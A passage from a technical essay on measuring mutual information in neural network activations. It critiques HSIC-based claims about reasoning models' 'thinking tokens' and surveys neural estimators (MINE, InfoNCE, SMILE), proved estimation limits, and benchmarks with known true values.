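Simai and colleagues proved that no formula can convert between HSIC and mutual information. They fix the Gaussian kernels and compare two pairs of variables with different amounts of mutual information. Multiplying one variable in a pair by a positive number a leaves the mutual information unchanged, because the multiplication is invertible. But as a shrinks towards zero, the kernel assigns nearly the same similarity to any two values of that variable, and HSIC falls continuously to zero. A separate a can therefore be chosen for each pair so that both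 have the same HSIC while their mutual information still differs. This means mutual information is not a function of HSIC, increasing or otherwise.

Simai and colleagues needed this result to criticise a rival method of concept erasure, Obliviator, which tries to preserve the rest of the activation by *maximising* an HSIC. They argue that this favours whatever the kernel happens to be sensitive to. They had no objection to driving HSIC towards zero, as their own method does, because zero means the same thing on both scales. (They also note that suitable normalisation can bring the two maxima into agreement under extra assumptions.)

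### The claim about "Wait"

In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) used HSIC as an estimate of mutual information in reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They studied QwQ-32B and five models that DeepSeek made by further training existing Llama and Qwen models in reasoning. For 100 competition mathematics problems, they recorded the last-layer activation at each step of the model's output, over roughly the first 500 tokens. They also ran the correct answer through the model and recorded its activation, then computed the HSIC between the two at every step.

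Most scores were low and steady, but a few were much higher. Qian and colleagues counted a score as a peak if it exceeded the third quartile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range. Peaks made up 0.5% to 4.8% of the steps. They often occurred where the model was about to write a word such as "So", "Hmm", "Wait" or "Therefore". Qian and colleagues concluded that the activations at these "thinking tokens" are especially informative about the correct answer.

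The average scores are hard to read as amounts of information:

| Original model | Average score before reasoning training | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.086 | 0.128 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.040 | 0.060 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.31 | 3.35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.77 | 4.04 |

After reasoning training, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scores about 67 times as high as the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but it is implausible that its activations carry 67 times as much information about the answers. The scores depend far more on model family than on size or training. Differences in the scale of the activations could easily cause this, because changing the scale relative to the bandwidth changes HSIC but not mutual information. Qian and colleagues chose the bandwidth by a grid search between 50 and 400 but don't give the selection criterion.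 In the two-group example above, changing only the bandwidth over the same range changed HSIC 28-fold.

The scores rose with reasoning training in all five models, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6. That comparison is more informative than one between model families, but further training can also change the scale of the activations.

The Qwen scores have a more basic problem. Their averages lie between 1.3 and 4.0, but Qian and colleagues give the same formula as above, with Gaussian kernels for both variables, and that formula can't produce a value greater than 1. Every diagonal entry of K is 1 and no entry is negative, so the trace of K after centring is at most n − 1. The same is true of L. Both centred matrices are positive semidefinite, so the trace of their product can't exceed the product of their traces, which is at most (n − 1)², and the formula divides by (n − 1)². The value can approach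 1 only when there are two samples. For large n the maximum is about one quarter, which is what the two equal groups gave above. The reported averages must therefore come from some rescaling or a different version of HSIC, and the paper mentions neither. Some normalised versions of HSIC can exceed 1, so the scores may come from one of those.

The paper also doesn't define n, the number of samples, or make clear what the samples are. HSIC compares many pairs of examples, but the paper plots a separate curve for each problem, and each step of a problem has only one activation and one answer. With n = 1, the formula is zero divided by zero.

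A later paper, *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (Yauw, Kou and Yang, 2026), followed the same HSIC implementation and subsampled 512 coordinates from each activation. This would make sense if each coordinate served as a sample, since the tables would then have one row per coordinate and grow large quickly. If so, the score has little to do with how activations and answers vary together across problems. For a wide bandwidth, it would be approximately the squared covariance between the coordinates of the two activations, divided by σ⁴. That quantity measures how much one vector resembles the other, and it would quadruple if either vector doubled in length. This reading is a guess that neither paper confirms.

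Whatever the samples are, the true mutual information almost certainly has no peaks. By the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, the last-layer activation at each position identifies all the text up to that point, including the problem. The model writes its chain of thought from the problem, without access to the reference answer, so the chain adds no information about that answer beyond what the problem contains. Across a population of problems, the mutual information with the answer is therefore the same at the first step, at "Wait" and at the last step. However, *usable* information could rise at particular words. One could check this by training probes to predict the answer from activations at those words and at others, then comparing their losses on new problems.

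Qian and colleagues support their interpretation with two theorems, Fano's inequality and its companion bound, applied to the whole sequence of activations. Both hold for mutual information, but HSIC scores can't be substituted for it. The theorems also sum only the information each activation provides beyond all the earlier ones, so an activation that repeats information from earlier activations would add nothing, however high its own score.

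The rarity of the peaks isn't strong evidence for special moments either. If the scores followed a bell curve, 0.35% of them would count as peaks under the same rule, or about 1.8 in 508 steps. The smallest DeepSeek model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 2.6. If the scores followed an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, 4.8% would count as peaks, the same share as in the model with the most peaks. More interestingly, the same kinds of words kept turning up. In the conference version of the paper, Qian and colleagues found largely the same words on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On medical exam questions, "Let", "So" and "But" remained common, but "She", "He" and "Admin" also appeared. They also specify there that the correct answer includes its worked reasoning steps. If the score measures resemblance between activations, it could reflect the style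 of a worked solution as well as its content.

### How the peaks depend on the bandwidth

Yauw and colleagues varied the bandwidth on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and recorded how many problems had at least one peak. They used 200 problems of each kind:

| Bandwidth | Mathematics | Code | Logic | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 89.5% | 41.5% | 46.5% |
| 25 | 52% | 91% | 0% | 9.5% |
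| 50 | 62.5% | 94% | 0% | 4% |
| 100 | 82.5% | 100% | 22% | 22% |
| 200 | 94% | 100% | 60.5% | 88% |

(For code at a bandwidth of 50, their main results give 79.5% instead of 94%.)

The tokens at the peaks also changed with the bandwidth. On mathematics and code, peaks fell mostly on punctuation and spaces at bandwidths of 25 and below, and on words such as "So", "Let" and "That" at 100 and above. Yauw and colleagues describe the wider kernel as a smoother that brings out the meaningful words. But the information an activation carries can't depend on the bandwidth an analyst chooses, and someone who had chosen 25 might have concluded that punctuation was important.

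They also had each model solve the same 200 mathematics problems three times with different random seeds. For each problem with any peaks, they divided the number of peak tokens shared by all three runs by the number found in any run. The average was 0.23 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.28 for the 14-billion one and 0.09 for Llama. The most stable peak was the opening token of the chain of thought, which is nearly always the same for a given model, such as "Okay" for the larger Qwen. Problems with more stable peaks did not have significantly more consistent answers in any of the three models.

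Yauw and colleagues nevertheless conclude that statistics about the peaks distinguish "genuine" from "lucky" reasoning. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this conclusion is circular. A problem counts as genuine if the model solves it in all three runs and at least one peak recurs in all three. It counts as lucky if the model solves it at least once and no peak recurs. The model solved 188 of the 200 problems in all three runs and never solved the other 12. It therefore solved all 120 "lucky" problems every time, and only the recurrence of peaks separated them from the 68 "genuine" ones.

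The direction of the effect also looks wrong. They report that genuine problems have fewer peaks, but 106 of the 200 problems had no peaks in any run. None of those could count as genuine, so at least 94 of the 120 lucky problems had no peaks.

### Suppressing the words

One experiment by Qian and colleagues doesn't depend on the meaning of HSIC. They set the probability of the thinking tokens to zero, so the models couldn't write them, and tested the models on three sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell substantially. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen other tokens had little or no effect.

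This intervenes on the model's output, so it provides evidence about what the model needs to reason well. The HSIC scores only supplied the list of words, and a list from any other source could be tested the same way. The fall in accuracy wasn't perfectly steady as the list grew. Qian and colleagues noticed that a model unable to write "Wait" sometimes wrote "But wait" instead, which suggests that it needed some way to express the thought.

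The comparison with random tokens is weaker than it seems, because "So" and "Let" are among the most common words in a mathematical argument, while most tokens in a model's vocabulary rarely occur in one. Banning a few rare tokens would do little harm whatever their role. A better control would ban equally common words that had no peaks, but the paper doesn't describe one.

Qian and colleagues also tried to use the words to improve the models. In one method, whenever a model produced a thinking token, they ran the activation through the same layer a second time. This raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on AIME24 by 20% relative to its earlier score, but AIME24 is a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, so the gain is a few problems at most. In another method, they added a thinking token to the end of the model's output and let it continue, which improved accuracy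 on two easier sets of problems at the same token budget. Both results fit the idea that these words prompt useful further computation, and would fit it equally well even if the activations at "Wait" carried no more information about the answer than those at any other word.

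## Neural estimators and the limits proved for all estimators

Nearest-neighbour and kernel estimates require choosing a measure of distance in advance. A neural estimator instead trains a network to find how the two variables are related. This removes the choice of distance but introduces other errors, and theorists have proved further limits that apply to every estimator.

### From telling pairs apart to counting bits

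A true pair is an activation R with its own label Y. Shuffling the labels among the examples gives pairs in which R and Y are independent. Mutual information is the KL divergence of the true pairs' distribution from the shuffled pairs' distribution, so it is large when true pairs are easy to tell from shuffled ones.

A critic is a network T(r, y) that takes a pair and returns a score, which should be high if the pair is likely to be a true one. The ideal score is

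T*(r, y) = ln [p(r, y) / (p(r)·p(y))]

and its average over true pairs is the mutual information in nats. An ordinary classifier can learn this score. If a pair is nine times as common among true pairs as among shuffled ones, a classifier trained on equal numbers of both should give odds of 9 to 1 that the pair is true. The logarithm of those odds is the ideal score.

In the earlier example of a reading that is right 90% of the time, matches are 1.8 times as common among true pairs as among shuffled ones, and mismatches are 0.2 times as common. The ideal scores are 0.59 for a match and −1.61 for a mismatch. Their average over true pairs is 0.37 nats, which is the same 0.53 bits as before.

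With a critic that isn't ideal, the average score can be anything. A critic that gives every pair a score of 100 would produce an estimate of 100 nats. The Donsker–Varadhan bound subtracts a penalty for high scores on shuffled pairs:

I(R;Y) ≥ E_true[T] − ln E_shuffled[e^T]

where E is an average over all pairs of that kind. The constant 100 now cancels out. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, give a short proof that the bound holds for any critic. Multiply the shuffled distribution by e^T and rescale it so that the probabilities sum to one. The gap between the two sides of the inequality is the KL divergence of the true distribution from this new one, so it cannot be negative. It plays the same role as a probe's approximation gap.

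A related bound, called NWJ after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, avoids the logarithm:

I(R;Y) ≥ E_true[T] − E_shuffled[e^(T−1)]

For any given critic, the NWJ bound is no higher than the Donsker–Varadhan bound, because ln x never exceeds x/e. In the example above, if a critic scores matches 1 and mismatches 0, the Donsker–Varadhan bound is 0.28 nats and the NWJ bound is 0.22, while the true value is 0.37. The advantage of the NWJ bound is that it can be estimated without bias from averages over a fresh sample.

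### MINE and InfoNCE

Belghazi and colleagues' estimator, MINE, uses gradient ascent to maximise the Donsker–Varadhan expression. Each step draws a batch of true pairs, shuffles one side to make false ones, scores both sets and adjusts the critic. The gradient has the average of e^T in its denominator. Estimating that average from one small batch biases the gradient, so MINE uses a running average over recent batches.

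Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, pointed out that MINE's estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound. Because the logarithm curves downwards, the logarithm of a sample mean is, on average, lower than the logarithm of the true mean. MINE subtracts this logarithm, which raises the estimate, while an imperfect critic lowers it. They also showed that the running average gives correct gradients for a different expression, which is a valid lower bound, so someone who trains a critic this way could report that bound instead.

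InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018, turns the task into a multiple-choice question. Given a batch of K true pairs, the critic scores each activation against all K labels in the batch, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that each label is the activation's own. The estimate is

ln K − cross-entropy of the K-way choice

This has the same form as a probe's estimate, with the position of the true partner as the label and ln K as its entropy. Cross-entropy is never negative, so the estimate can't exceed ln K, however closely related the variables are. With a batch of 64, the cap is 4.2 nats, or 6 bits. Each further bit requires doubling the batch, so reaching 20 bits takes a batch of about a million. If the critic has to process every combination separately, it must compute about 10^12 scores. Poole and colleagues were the first to prove that InfoNCE is,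 on average, a lower bound on mutual information. They also proposed a family of bounds between NWJ and InfoNCE that raises the cap to ln(K/α), where α is between 0 and 1, but increases the variance.

The cap does not distort the estimate for a yes/no label. Suppose a batch of 64 contains 32 examples of each label, and the activation determines the label. The critic can narrow the choice to the 32 candidates with the right label but no further. The cross-entropy is then ln 32, and the estimate is ln 64 − ln 32 = ln 2 nats, or 1 bit.

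The cap matters more when both variables are complicated. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) observes that a network can pick out a video's next frame from a random set of frames by recognising just a few of the objects. Once it can do this, further training does little to make it represent the rest.

### An average that depends on rare events

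MINE and NWJ have no such cap, but both need the average of an exponential over shuffled pairs. Suppose there are a million equally common images, and each true pair consists of two copies of the same image. The mutual information is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. The ratio of a pair's true probability to its shuffled probability is a million if the two images match and zero otherwise. This ratio averages 1 over shuffled pairs, but that average comes entirely from the one pair in a million that matches by chance.

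A sample of 1,000 shuffled pairs contains no match about 99.9% of the time. With an ideal critic, the NWJ estimate is then 14.8 nats. If the sample contains one match, the estimate is about −985 nats. The estimates average to the correct 13.8 nats over many samples, but an estimate from a single sample is off by at least 1 nat.

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that this problem is general. With an ideal critic and n shuffled pairs, the variance of the average ratio is at least

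(e^I − 1)/n

where I is the mutual information in nats. The proof takes three steps. The variance of the ratio over shuffled pairs is the average of its square minus 1. Weighting shuffled pairs by the ratio turns them into true pairs, so the average of the square equals the average ratio over *true* pairs. This average is at least e^I, because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, and the average log ratio over true pairs is I. Dividing by n gives the result.

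The NWJ estimate has at least this much variance for any n, and so does the Donsker–Varadhan estimate as n grows. At 20 nats, reducing this minimum variance to 1 requires about 485 million shuffled pairs. A less accurate critic can give an estimate with lower variance, but the bound is then looser.

For a balanced yes/no label, the ratio p(y|r)/p(y) can't exceed 2, because p(y|r) is at most 1 and p(y) is one half. The variance of the average ratio over n shuffled pairs is therefore at most 1/n, so with 1,000 pairs its standard deviation is at most about 0.03.

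Song and Ermon proposed a compromise called SMILE, which limits the exponentials on shuffled pairs:

E_true[T] − ln E_shuffled[clip(e^T, e^(−τ), e^τ)]

Here clip replaces any value outside the limits with the nearest limit. They trained the critic as an ordinary classifier of true and shuffled pairs and used this formula only for the final estimate. A small τ gives low variance, and an infinite τ gives the formula MINE uses. But with clipping, SMILE is no longer a lower bound. If τ is 5 and the critic gives every pair a score of 10, the estimate is 10 − 5 = 5 nats, even if the variables are independent. A critic trained as a classifier wouldn't score every pair this way, but it can be overconfident in less obvious ways.

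### Tests that don't require the true value

Nobody knows the true mutual information between two photographs, but any correct measure must satisfy certain relations. Song and Ermon checked three of these relations on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. One variable was an image and the other was its top t rows.

- *Independence.* With no rows visible, the estimate should be zero, and it shouldn't fall as more rows appear.
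- *Data processing.* Adding a second copy of the image and a smaller number of its top rows provides nothing new, so the estimate should stay the same.
- *Additivity.* Two unrelated images, each paired with its own top rows, should give twice the estimate for one.

They compared three critic-based methods with a generative one, which models the probabilities of the images directly:

| Estimator | Independence | Data processing (ideal ratio 1) | Additivity (ideal ratio 2) |
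|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | Good | Good | Near 1 when many rows are visible |
| MINE | Good | Poor on MNIST | Near 1 when many rows are visible |
| SMILE | Good | Good | Near 1 when many rows are visible |
| Generative model | Poor | Poor on CIFAR-10 | Near 2 |

No method passed all three tests. InfoNCE's cap would explain its failure on additivity, because an estimate that has already reached ln K for one image can't double for two. MINE and SMILE have no fixed cap, so their failure needs another explanation, and Song and Ermon suggest that training may have stalled. *DEMI* (2020), which proposes another estimator, repeated the tests on MNIST and found that SMILE without clipping had very high variance.

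These failures affect comparisons between layers as well as absolute values. An estimator that gives nearly the same answer for one image and for two could rate a layer that keeps half of its input about as highly as a layer that keeps all of it. The ranking would still be correct if the estimator were always wrong by the same factor.

### A ceiling for every method

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, asked whether a cleverer method could avoid these problems. They considered any procedure that takes N samples and returns a lower bound on mutual information that is correct with a probability of at least 99%, whatever the distribution of the data. They proved that if N is at least 50, then with a probability of at least 96% the procedure returns no more than

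2 ln N + 5 nats

even if the true value is a thousand nats.

A slightly simpler construction than theirs makes the idea easier to see. If we draw a list of 50N² pairs from the real distribution, we can define a new population in which these are the only possible pairs, all equally likely. Its mutual information can't exceed the entropy of a random choice from the list, which is ln(50N²), or 2 ln N + 3.9 nats.

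N samples drawn from the list look exactly like N samples from the real distribution unless some entry comes up twice. There are about N²/2 pairs of draws, and each pair has a 1 in 50N² chance of picking the same entry, so the probability of any repeat is at most 1%. The procedure has to return a correct bound for the list at least 99% of the time. Samples without a repeat don't show which population they came from, so on the real distribution the procedure must also return at most 2 ln N + 3.9 nats at least 98% of the time.

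McAllester and Stratos's proof keeps the most common values of the real distribution, replaces the rest with a limited number of equally likely values, and relies on the same calculation of how rarely repeats occur. They also proved that the ceiling is ln N even for someone who knows the distribution of true pairs exactly but has only N samples of shuffled pairs. If each shuffled pair had a 1 in N chance of being drawn from the true pairs instead, the KL divergence could not exceed ln N, and the sample would often contain none of those true pairs.

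This contradicted a theorem by Belghazi and colleagues that the number of samples MINE needs grows only polynomially with M, a limit on the size of the critic's scores. McAllester and Stratos found the mistake in the proof. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, in which the number of samples needed to estimate an average depends on the range of the quantity being averaged. Belghazi and colleagues used the range of the scores T where they needed the range of e^T. If scores lie between −10 and 10, their range is 20, but the exponentials range up to about 22,000. The correct number of samples therefore grows exponentially with M. Since the Donsker–Varadhan estimate can't exceed the difference between the highest and lowest scores, M has to grow with the information being measured.

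The correction doesn't affect another theorem by Belghazi and colleagues, that MINE converges to the true value as the sample grows without limit, given a suitable critic. That theorem doesn't specify how large a sample is enough. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) describes later error bounds for critics with one hidden layer and bounded weights. In these bounds, a larger critic can approximate the ideal score better but needs more data to train.

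### Subtracting two entropies

The theorem limits what a procedure can guarantee, and an estimate without a guarantee can still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos suggested estimating both terms of

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

by training one model to predict X alone and another to predict X from Y. Each model's cross-entropy is an upper bound on the corresponding entropy, and it is fairly easy to measure. If the loss never exceeds 1,000 nats, 10,000 test examples give a fixed model's average loss to within about 14 nats with 95% confidence. But the difference between two bounds can be too high or too low, as with the negative gains for BERT.

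They applied the method to pairs of related news articles and to English sentences with their German translations, using neural language models. The estimates were 120 bits for the articles and 55 bits for the translations. For shuffled pairs, where the true value should be near zero, the estimates were −2.4 and −2.6 bits, so the method has errors of at least a few bits. It was the most accurate of the methods they compared on artificial data with known mutual information. The theorem implies that a guaranteed lower bound of 120 bits would require at least 10^17 article pairs.

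Nobody can guarantee that an entropy is large, because text that looks unpredictable to every existing model might be predictable to a much better one. McAllester and Stratos remark that lower bounds on entropy can be viewed as proofs that superintelligence doesn't exist.

When a concept label has few values, this subtraction is the probe estimate described earlier. It is still a lower bound, up to a small error, because counting labels gives H(Y) almost exactly.

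### Which measurements the ceiling affects

With 10,000 samples, the ceiling is 23.4 nats, or about 34 bits. A balanced true/false label has an entropy of 1 bit, a set of 45 grammatical tags has at most 5.5 bits, and the identity of a word from a vocabulary of 100,000 has at most 17 bits. The theorem therefore places no practical limit on estimates of how much information an activation carries about a label.

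The ceiling does limit estimates of the mutual information between a layer and its input, or between two layers. If a language model's activations identify a long passage, the true value is the entropy of the passage, which can easily be hundreds of bits. A million samples raise the ceiling only to 47 bits. So without assumptions, no one could show from samples that one layer carries 200 bits about the input and another carries 300.

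Assumptions can remove the ceiling. If two numbers follow a joint Gaussian distribution, their mutual information depends only on their correlation ρ:

I = −½ ln(1 − ρ²)

But Foresti and colleagues point out that large values of mutual information remain hard to measure even then. A correlation of 0.999999 corresponds to 6.6 nats, and overestimating the correlation by one millionth makes the estimate infinite.

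It is also impossible to guarantee from samples that the mutual information between two continuous variables is small. Suppose two numbers between 0 and 1 are independent, except that one time in a billion the second copies the first to within e^(−a). A sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain no copies. Yet the copying adds roughly a/10⁹ nats to the mutual information, which can be arbitrarily large because a has no upper limit. *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions* (2020) uses a construction of this kind to show that samples can't in general determine mutual information accurately.

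Rare events can't have this effect on a label, because they can add only a little information about a variable with few values. But labels have a different problem that is more serious for probing.

### Labels that look like coin flips

Suppose that activations vary continuously, so that no two examples share one. Consider two ways in which the labels could arise:

- *Random labels.* Someone flips a fair coin for each example as it arrives. The label has nothing to do with the activation, and the mutual information is 0 bits.
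- *A fixed function.* Someone flipped a coin for every possible activation long ago and wrote the results in a table. The activation now determines the label, and the mutual information is 1 bit.

In both cases, a researcher who collects N examples sees N different activations, each with a label set by a separate coin flip. Whether the flips happened when the examples were collected or long before doesn't affect the data, so no analysis of the sample can tell the two cases apart.

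A finite table avoids the technical problems of one with infinitely many entries. If we divide the possible activations into 10^14 equally likely cells and flip one coin per cell to set its label, the mutual information is still almost exactly 1 bit. The probability that any of 10,000 examples share a cell is at most one in two million, and if none do, the labels are again independent coin flips.

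Suppose a test correctly reports "no information" 95% of the time when the labels are random. Averaged over all possible tables, it must also report "no information" about 95% of the time when the activation determines the label. So for at least one table, it is wrong about 95% of the time. This holds for any method, including probes of any size, MINE and nearest neighbours. A larger sample doesn't help, because the table could have more cells.

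This is consistent with proofs that some estimators converge. Given enough data from any one table, a flexible learner would sample every cell many times and learn the labels, but no sample size chosen in advance is enough for every table.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) includes a similar argument as an exercise. It concerns tests of the hypothesis that Y is a function of X, with the rate of false rejections kept below a set limit for every distribution. The coin-flip argument implies that if X is continuous, such a test can hardly ever reject the hypothesis even when Y is pure noise, because otherwise it would also reject too often when Y comes from a table. By contrast, the same book proves that a test of *independence* can be valid for every distribution and still be powerful.

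Some real concepts come close to being random tables. A label encrypted with a secret key would look like coin flips to anyone who couldn't break the cipher. In the earlier, more ordinary case of a language model with random weights, a probe would find little or none of the 1 bit about truth on new statements. A sample of activations and labels could not establish that the information is there, but the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues can, because it relies on how the network computes its activations.

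### Presence and absence

A probe can show that activations carry information about labels without any assumption about how the two are related. Suppose a probe correctly labels 300 of 500 new statements from a population where true and false are equally common. If the activations carried no information, each answer would have a 50% chance of being right, and a score at least this high would occur about five times in a million. With 95% confidence, the probe's accuracy on the whole population is at least 56%, so by Fano's inequality the activations carry at least 0.01 bits. If the probe labeled all 500 correctly, the lower bound would be 0.94 bits. This requires only that the test statements are drawn independently from the population and were not used to train or choose the probe.

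A score of 250 out of 500 doesn't show that the activations lack information about the labels. The mutual information could be zero, or 1 bit in a form that this probe can't decode. Trying more probes rules out more possible relations between activations and labels, but can't rule out all of them.

A larger version of the two-sign example shows how much harder it can be to find a rule than to check it. Suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates, each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is the product of all of them. Any 4,095 of the coordinates carry no information about the label, so studying them would reveal nothing, however many examples were available. But someone who thought of multiplying all the signs could confirm the rule with 20 examples, since a wrong rule would fit all 20 only about one time in a million.

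Determining what an activation adds to a baseline is even harder, because it can be impossible to show that it adds anything. Showing that layer 10 contains information about a label that layer 9 lacks requires showing that layer 9 doesn't already determine the label. This is impossible if activations at layer 9 never repeat, by the coin-flip argument. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* contains a general theorem on how hard it is to test such conditional relations when the baseline is continuous, and an exercise extends it to discrete baselines whose values rarely repeat.

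*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (2026) describes one form of the problem. However precisely someone measures the baseline, the relevant information could be in its finer digits. It is still an open question whether a finite-precision test could eventually give the right answer for every distribution with a density.

A baseline that only identifies the word is easier to estimate, because common words repeat. If "love" appears 500 times, sometimes as a noun and sometimes as a verb, the word alone doesn't determine the part of speech. Pimentel and colleagues' gain from context is therefore better supported for common words than for rare ones.

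To guarantee that information is absent, one has to know something about how the activations arose. Poole and colleagues describe an upper bound on mutual information for cases where the probability of one variable given the other is known, as when an analyst adds noise of a known kind. Suppose a company limits every activation to a length of at most L and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate. The noisy activation then carries at most

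L²/(2σ²) nats

about the original activation, and by the data-processing inequality no more than that about any concept label. This holds for every reader and every concept, and nobody needs to train a probe to check it. The price is high, though. For an activation with 4,096 coordinates of size about 1, L is 64. Bringing the limit down to 0.005 nats takes noise with a standard deviation of 640 in every coordinate, which would destroy nearly everything else in the activation too.

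## How estimators perform when the true value is known

An estimator can be accurate even if it comes with no guarantees. To test its accuracy, researchers construct data whose mutual information they can calculate, run the estimator on a sample, and compare the estimate with the true value.

### Gaussian data and distortions of it

Researchers usually test estimators on pairs of jointly Gaussian variables, because the mutual information of each pair depends only on its correlation. A correlation of 0.75 gives 0.60 bits. If two vectors consist of several independent pairs, with one variable from each pair in each vector, their mutual information is the sum of the pairs' values.

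In *Beyond Normal*, Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023) argued that testing on Gaussian data makes estimators look better than they are. They made the same data harder by applying one function to X and another to Y, which squeezed numbers into the range from 0 to 1, stretched the extremes, or rolled a line up into a spiral. Mutual information stays the same as long as each function is continuous and injective, so the true value is still known. They assembled forty tasks and ran each estimator on 10,000 examples.

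Two of the tasks resemble finding a concept in an activation. In both, X and Y are each vectors of 25 numbers. In the first task, every number has a correlation of 0.5 with every other, and the Kraskov nearest-neighbour estimator did well. In the second, two numbers in X are each correlated with a different number in Y, at 0.8, and the remaining 23 on each side are noise. The true value is 1.47 bits, and the Kraskov estimate was about a tenth of that. With five numbers on each side instead of 25, the estimate was about 70% of the true value. Critic-based estimators such as MINE were much more stable, because a critic can learn to ignore the noise.

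Critic-based estimators have trouble with data wound into a spiral. Czyż and colleagues started with X, a pair of independent Gaussian variables, the first of which has a correlation of 0.8 with Y. They then rotated each point X around the origin by an angle proportional to its squared distance from the origin, which winds the pattern into a spiral. This rotation can be undone, so X still carries 0.74 bits about Y, but the estimates got worse as the spiral got tighter. In a related test, critic-based estimators were accurate up to about 7 bits on Gaussian data but only up to about 3 bits after the winding.

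A much simpler method did best on the plain Gaussian tasks. It assumes that the data are Gaussian and calculates the mutual information from the correlations. It needs few examples and still works under mild distortions, but it fails on the spiral, where the data are far from Gaussian.

### Images that share only a label

Gaussian vectors are very different from images or text. Lee and Rhee (2024), in *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets*, used pairs of real images whose mutual information is known. They chose the digit 0 or 1 at random and then picked two different handwritten images of that digit, X and Y. The images have nothing in common except the label C, so I(X;Y) can't exceed H(C), which is 1 bit. If some function identifies the digit in any image without error, applying it to both images gives the same label, so I(X;Y) is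 also at least H(C) by the data-processing inequality. The mutual information is then exactly 1 bit.

Tiling several independent images into one gives larger values, such as 4 bits for four images. To get smaller values, Lee and Rhee gave Y the wrong label with probability β, which leaves 1 − h(β) bits per image, where h is the entropy of a yes/no variable. For example, an error rate of 11% leaves half a bit.

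Two images with the same label share 1 bit only if the class can be decoded from each without error. If each image instead revealed its class only through a reading that is right 90% of the time, the readings from the two images would agree 82% of the time, and the images would share 0.32 bits. Anyone who still assumed the true value was 1 bit would wrongly conclude that an accurate estimator had missed about two thirds of the information.

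Lee and Rhee avoided this by choosing labels that are very easy to decode. Besides the digits, they used embeddings of film reviews from a BERT model fine-tuned to recognise whether a review was positive. A small classifier can decode either label almost perfectly. The benchmark therefore tests estimators only where an excellent probe already exists, so good results on it can't be extended to concepts that are hard to decode.

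Early tests on these easy labels gave accurate estimates. Lee and Rhee resized the images from 100 pixels to 10,000 while keeping the true value at 1 bit. MINE's estimate went from 0.996 to 0.997 bits and InfoNCE's from 0.984 to 0.985. They concluded that the number of dimensions doesn't affect accuracy.

I think this conclusion is too broad. The resizing test added coordinates without adding any irrelevant variation, because enlarging an image fills the new pixels with blends of the old ones. In another test, Lee and Rhee placed the digits on unrelated photographs. When the true value was 2 bits, every estimator became much less accurate once the photograph exceeded about 40% of its full strength, and at full strength only MINE gave an estimate above zero. The difficulty of an activation with 4,096 coordinates depends on how much they vary for reasons unrelated to the concept.

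Larger true values caused more trouble. The table gives the typical error in bits (the root of the mean squared error):

| Data and true value | NWJ | InfoNCE | MINE | SMILE, τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 2 bits | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Images, 2 bits | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Text, 2 bits | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Gaussian, 10 bits | 2.98 | 4.29 | 1.40 | 1.29 |
| Images, 10 bits | 1.26 | 4.09 | 1.80 | 3.00 |
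| Text, 10 bits | 1.63 | 4.21 | 1.42 | 0.87 |

InfoNCE's error at 10 bits comes almost entirely from its cap, which is 6 bits for the batches of 64 that Lee and Rhee used. No other method was best on all three kinds of data. SMILE had the lowest error of these four on text and the second highest on images. (Lee and Rhee changed the true value during training and counted every estimate, including those made just after a change, so the errors of a fully trained critic would probably be smaller.)

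The estimators also became inaccurate once X and Y shared more than about 4 independent sources of information for Gaussian data, 36 for images and 64 for text. This problem doesn't arise in ordinary probing, because a single yes/no concept is one source.

### Estimates that rise through a network

Lee and Rhee also passed the image pairs through a ResNet-50 trained to classify digits, and estimated the mutual information between the two images' activations at each layer. The estimates were too low in the lower layers and much more accurate in the upper ones. They rose in steps at the points where the network changes the size of its output.

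True values can't rise in this way, because each layer's activations are a function of the layer before. In this experiment, they can't fall either if the network classifies the digits without error, because the top layer's activations then share the full label information, and those at every lower layer must share at least as much. No layer can share more, because the two images have only the label in common. The true value is therefore the same at every layer, and the whole rise is estimation error.

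Lee and Rhee take this as a reason to trust estimates from upper layers more than those from lower ones. It also means that estimating mutual information with a critic doesn't avoid the limitations of probes. A critic is a small network trained on a finite sample, so it too can miss information that is present. Its estimate partly measures how easy the label is to extract, much as V-information does, and it can rise with depth for the same reason that Alain and Bengio's linear probes improved. A researcher who saw MINE's estimate rise through the layers could easily report, mistakenly, that the network was gaining information about the label.

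### Nearest neighbours, critics and diffusion models

The most thorough recent comparison is the July 2026 benchmark by Foresti and colleagues. It includes nearest-neighbour and critic-based methods, as well as MINDE, an estimator based on diffusion models.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, one adds Gaussian noise to an example X, and the network learns to estimate the score, which is the direction in which the noisy example would become more probable. MINDE trains the network to do this both with and without knowing Y. If Y reveals something about X, the two answers differ, and the mutual information is the sum of the squared differences over all noise levels:

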